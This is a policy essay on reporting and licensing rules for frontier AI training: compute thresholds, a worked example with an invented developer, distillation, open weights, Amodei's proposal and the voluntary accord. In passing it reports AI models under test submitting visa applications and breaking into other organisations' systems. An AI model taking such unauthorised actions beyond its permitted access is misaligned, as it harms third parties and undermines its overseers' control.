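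Each company has since agreed to have a safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They report to the board committees, so a government that wants their findings will have to ask for them. Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the world's largest data centres, are not signatories.

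The administration does want to hear about accidents. In October its AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their models, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman said. Incident reports are valuable because they describe what models do outside the laboratory, but they are a poor way to find out who is building models, since a developer that has had no incidents, or has noticed none, has nothing to report.

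The choice of office affects what companies will disclose. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, so foreign customers may fear that anything a company tells it will reach US intelligence agencies. An emergency-services office looks less threatening but probably employs few people who can judge a technical report. BIS understands chips and already has the licence files, but developers know it as the agency that refuses licences. Companies and their customers would more easily trust a civilian office that has its own technical staff and publishes a list of the agencies it shares filings with.

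Both the developer and the owner of the computers should file reports. If a developer rents its chips, the data centre's operator knows how many it used and for how long, while the developer knows what it made with them. Officials could compare the two reports, much as the IAEA compares an exporting state's report with the importing state's.

### One training run under each rule

Marlstone, an invented developer, plans to train a model in Virginia on 30,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips will do useful work at 40% of their 16-bit top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The total is

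30,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose every rule described so far were in force, including the two the United States dropped. Marlstone is a small company by revenue and plans to sell the model in Europe.

1. **10 January.** Marlstone approves the plan. It knows it will pass 10²⁵ operations, so it has until 24 January to notify the European Commission.
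2. **15 January.** Under the 2024 proposal, it emails BIS about the run, because 10²⁶ operations is within its plans for the next six months.
3. **1 March.** Training starts. The cluster's top speed is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, less than a third of the proposal's threshold, so the chips alone would not have triggered a report.
4. **10 March.** The run passes 10²⁵ operations.
5. **6 June.** It passes 10²⁶, three days before the end.
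6. **1 September.** Marlstone releases the model and publishes the report that California requires.
7. **1 October.** It wants to install a copy in a Brazilian company's data centre. Under the 2025 control on weights it needs a licence, and BIS would probably refuse.

Regulators would receive the European and proposed American filings before training starts, and California's after the model is finished. Under the weights control, Marlstone would apply for a license only if it wanted to hand over a copy of the weights. If it served its Brazilian customers over the internet from Virginia, it would never need to apply.

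The November 2026 chip rule wouldn't produce a filing either, although it would if a company with a Chinese parent rented the same 30,000 chips in Malaysia.

Marlstone could also avoid the American thresholds by stopping training after 97 days, at about 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would be hardly any worse. A developer could also try dividing its work into separate runs. The 2024 proposal counted the operations in "any AI model training run", which leaves unclear whether later training belongs to the same run. The 2025 control and California's law add later training to the original total, which is the better approach. A rule-writer could also require a one-line notice at half the threshold, so that a company just under the limit would still appear in the records.

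### What escapes the triggers

Thresholds based on computing power become less effective as developers learn to train more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, matching the performance of a model that took 10²⁶ operations when BIS wrote the control on weights would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ today, which is below the American thresholds but above the European one. At the 40% efficiency assumed for Marlstone, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below all of these thresholds.

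A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but also more companies whose work raises no concern. The better remedy is to review the number every year. BIS said in 2024 that it would update its thresholds, but it expected the updates to limit how many companies had to report, which suggests that it meant to raise them. Officials therefore need to decide whether to track only the few companies at the frontier, which requires raising the threshold over time, or everyone who can reach a fixed level of ability, which requires lowering it.

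A company can also copy a stronger model's skills by training its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. This takes far less computing than the original training run. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had put more than 16 million exchanges through its Claude models using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is the company's own account of its competitors. Export filings would not reveal such copying, because no chips or weights were exported, but the model's seller could see the accounts, much as a DNA supplier sees a suspicious order. A rule could require sellers to report such campaigns and share the details with one another, so that a buyer couldn't move to the next company.

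Published weights escape tracking in the same way as published encryption code, because nobody has a list of the users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a study by the Republican chairs of two House committees that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users of Chinese models. None of them needed to file anything under American export rules, which cover what leaves the country. A Chinese company that downloaded published American weights would not need to file anything either.

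The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under such a ban, contractors would presumably have to declare which models they use, so the government would learn a good deal about how widely its suppliers use Chinese models but nothing about the rest of the economy. For published models generally, a filing would add little information except how much computing the developer used.

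Domestic rules also have limited reach abroad. The 2024 proposal covered companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, but apparently not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. An American developer could have trained its model through a British subsidiary and argued that the subsidiary had no duty to report. The EU avoids this problem by basing its rule on where a company sells the model. A Chinese developer that sells only in China would report to neither the US nor the EU, and it may use Chinese chips, so chip export licences might not reveal it either.

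### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Some people in the industry want the government to do more than collect reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

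Resident evaluators would give the government more information than any reporting form. They could see models that a company had not announced, and compare what it reported with what its engineers were doing. The waiting period would also set a deadline for someone to look at each new model. But requiring companies to wait for a "much stronger" model to be cleared depends on an agreed way to measure strength, so it has the same weakness as other rules triggered by a model's abilities.

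David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December report *AI leaders beg*. That is when an industry gets the rules it wants, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is natural because Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have the staff and money to comply. But the law would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training.

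The cost of each part of the plan is a better guide than its proposer's motives. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. Marlstone's run uses 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 each. Reporting adds less than 0.1% to that, so a start-up with enough money for the chips can also afford to report.

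Requiring a license would cost companies far more than requiring a report. If Marlstone's chips stood idle for 62 days, the average time BIS took to process an export application in 2025, the delay would cost about $89 million. A large company could use its chips to serve customers while it waited, but a start-up with one unfinished model might have no customers. Regulatory capture is therefore a serious objection to a licensing rule but a weak one to a reporting rule, whoever proposes it.

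The accord has this problem too. Mascellino notes that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that the accord's measures could later become law. If they do, six companies will have had a head start in deciding what the law requires of the others. An administration that worries about capture should make sure that smaller developers and outside researchers take part in the meetings.

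### Permission, a report, or neither

The case for licensing is that some mistakes can't be undone. Once a company has handed over the weights of a dangerous model, a penalty won't bring them back. A licence requirement lets officials act before the transfer and gives the applicant a reason to answer their questions fully. It also lets officials require better security, which a reporting rule doesn't. This case is most convincing for transfers of unpublished weights to foreign companies, because these are few and each has a named recipient.

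The case for licensing is much less convincing for training. Officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using test results from earlier ones. They could delay harmless work, and a developer that expected a refusal could train abroad or keep its run just below the threshold. The power to refuse would also let officials ask for private concessions, as the NSA did with Lotus. Any government that licenses training should copy the 30-day limit on encryption reviews.

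A reporting rule would not let the government stop a training run, but it would produce more honest and more complete filings. In the model of when filing is worthwhile, the risk of refusal disappears, leaving only the paperwork and the danger of leaks, both of which can be small. The companies are few and easy to identify, they know their plans months ahead, and they could face penalties for wrong answers. For a government that mainly wants to know who is building the largest models, a reporting rule is the best option available, and the 2024 proposal had most of its elements.

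Its biggest fault was asking for too much sensitive material. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the President decides that secrecy harms national defence. But a file describing how 15 companies protect their weights would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, and detailed results of biological tests could help the people the tests are meant to stop. BIS recognised the danger and asked for advice on how to store the answers. A safer design would put the routine facts (site, dates, chips, planned operations) in the filing and have officials read the test results on the developer's premises without taking copies.

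Reporting also can't help against a developer that is prepared to lie. The data centre's owner or electricity bills might expose the lie, but a developer that owns its chips and power plant could hide a training run for some time. The only remaining threat is punishment after discovery, which will not deter a company that expects to be far ahead by then.

Opponents of both rules can point out that companies already disclose a lot. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. Companies tell investors how large their data centres are. Officials can buy access to any commercial model and test it themselves. A fixed rule would need constant revision, whereas the accord took shape in weeks and its first deadlines fall three months after the signing. The accord would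 also do less to push developers or their customers towards countries with no reporting requirements.

These points are good reasons to keep a rule short, but they don't remove the need for one, because voluntary disclosure is least reliable when it matters most. A company chooses which incidents to announce, and outsiders can't tell how many it has kept quiet. The accord covers six companies, and any other company can build a model of the same size without telling anyone. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the problem of enforcement on the day of the signing, and the new deadlines don't solve it. If a signatory misses one, the White House can complain but can't fine it.

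The accord's auditors could still help with a future reporting rule. If the deadlines hold, they will be inside the companies by January and will know how many chips each company has and which models it is training. Congress could require them to confirm those facts to the government every quarter, while their findings about the models stayed with the board. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board receives the auditors' confirmations, it should include someone who has run a data centre and can spot implausible numbers.
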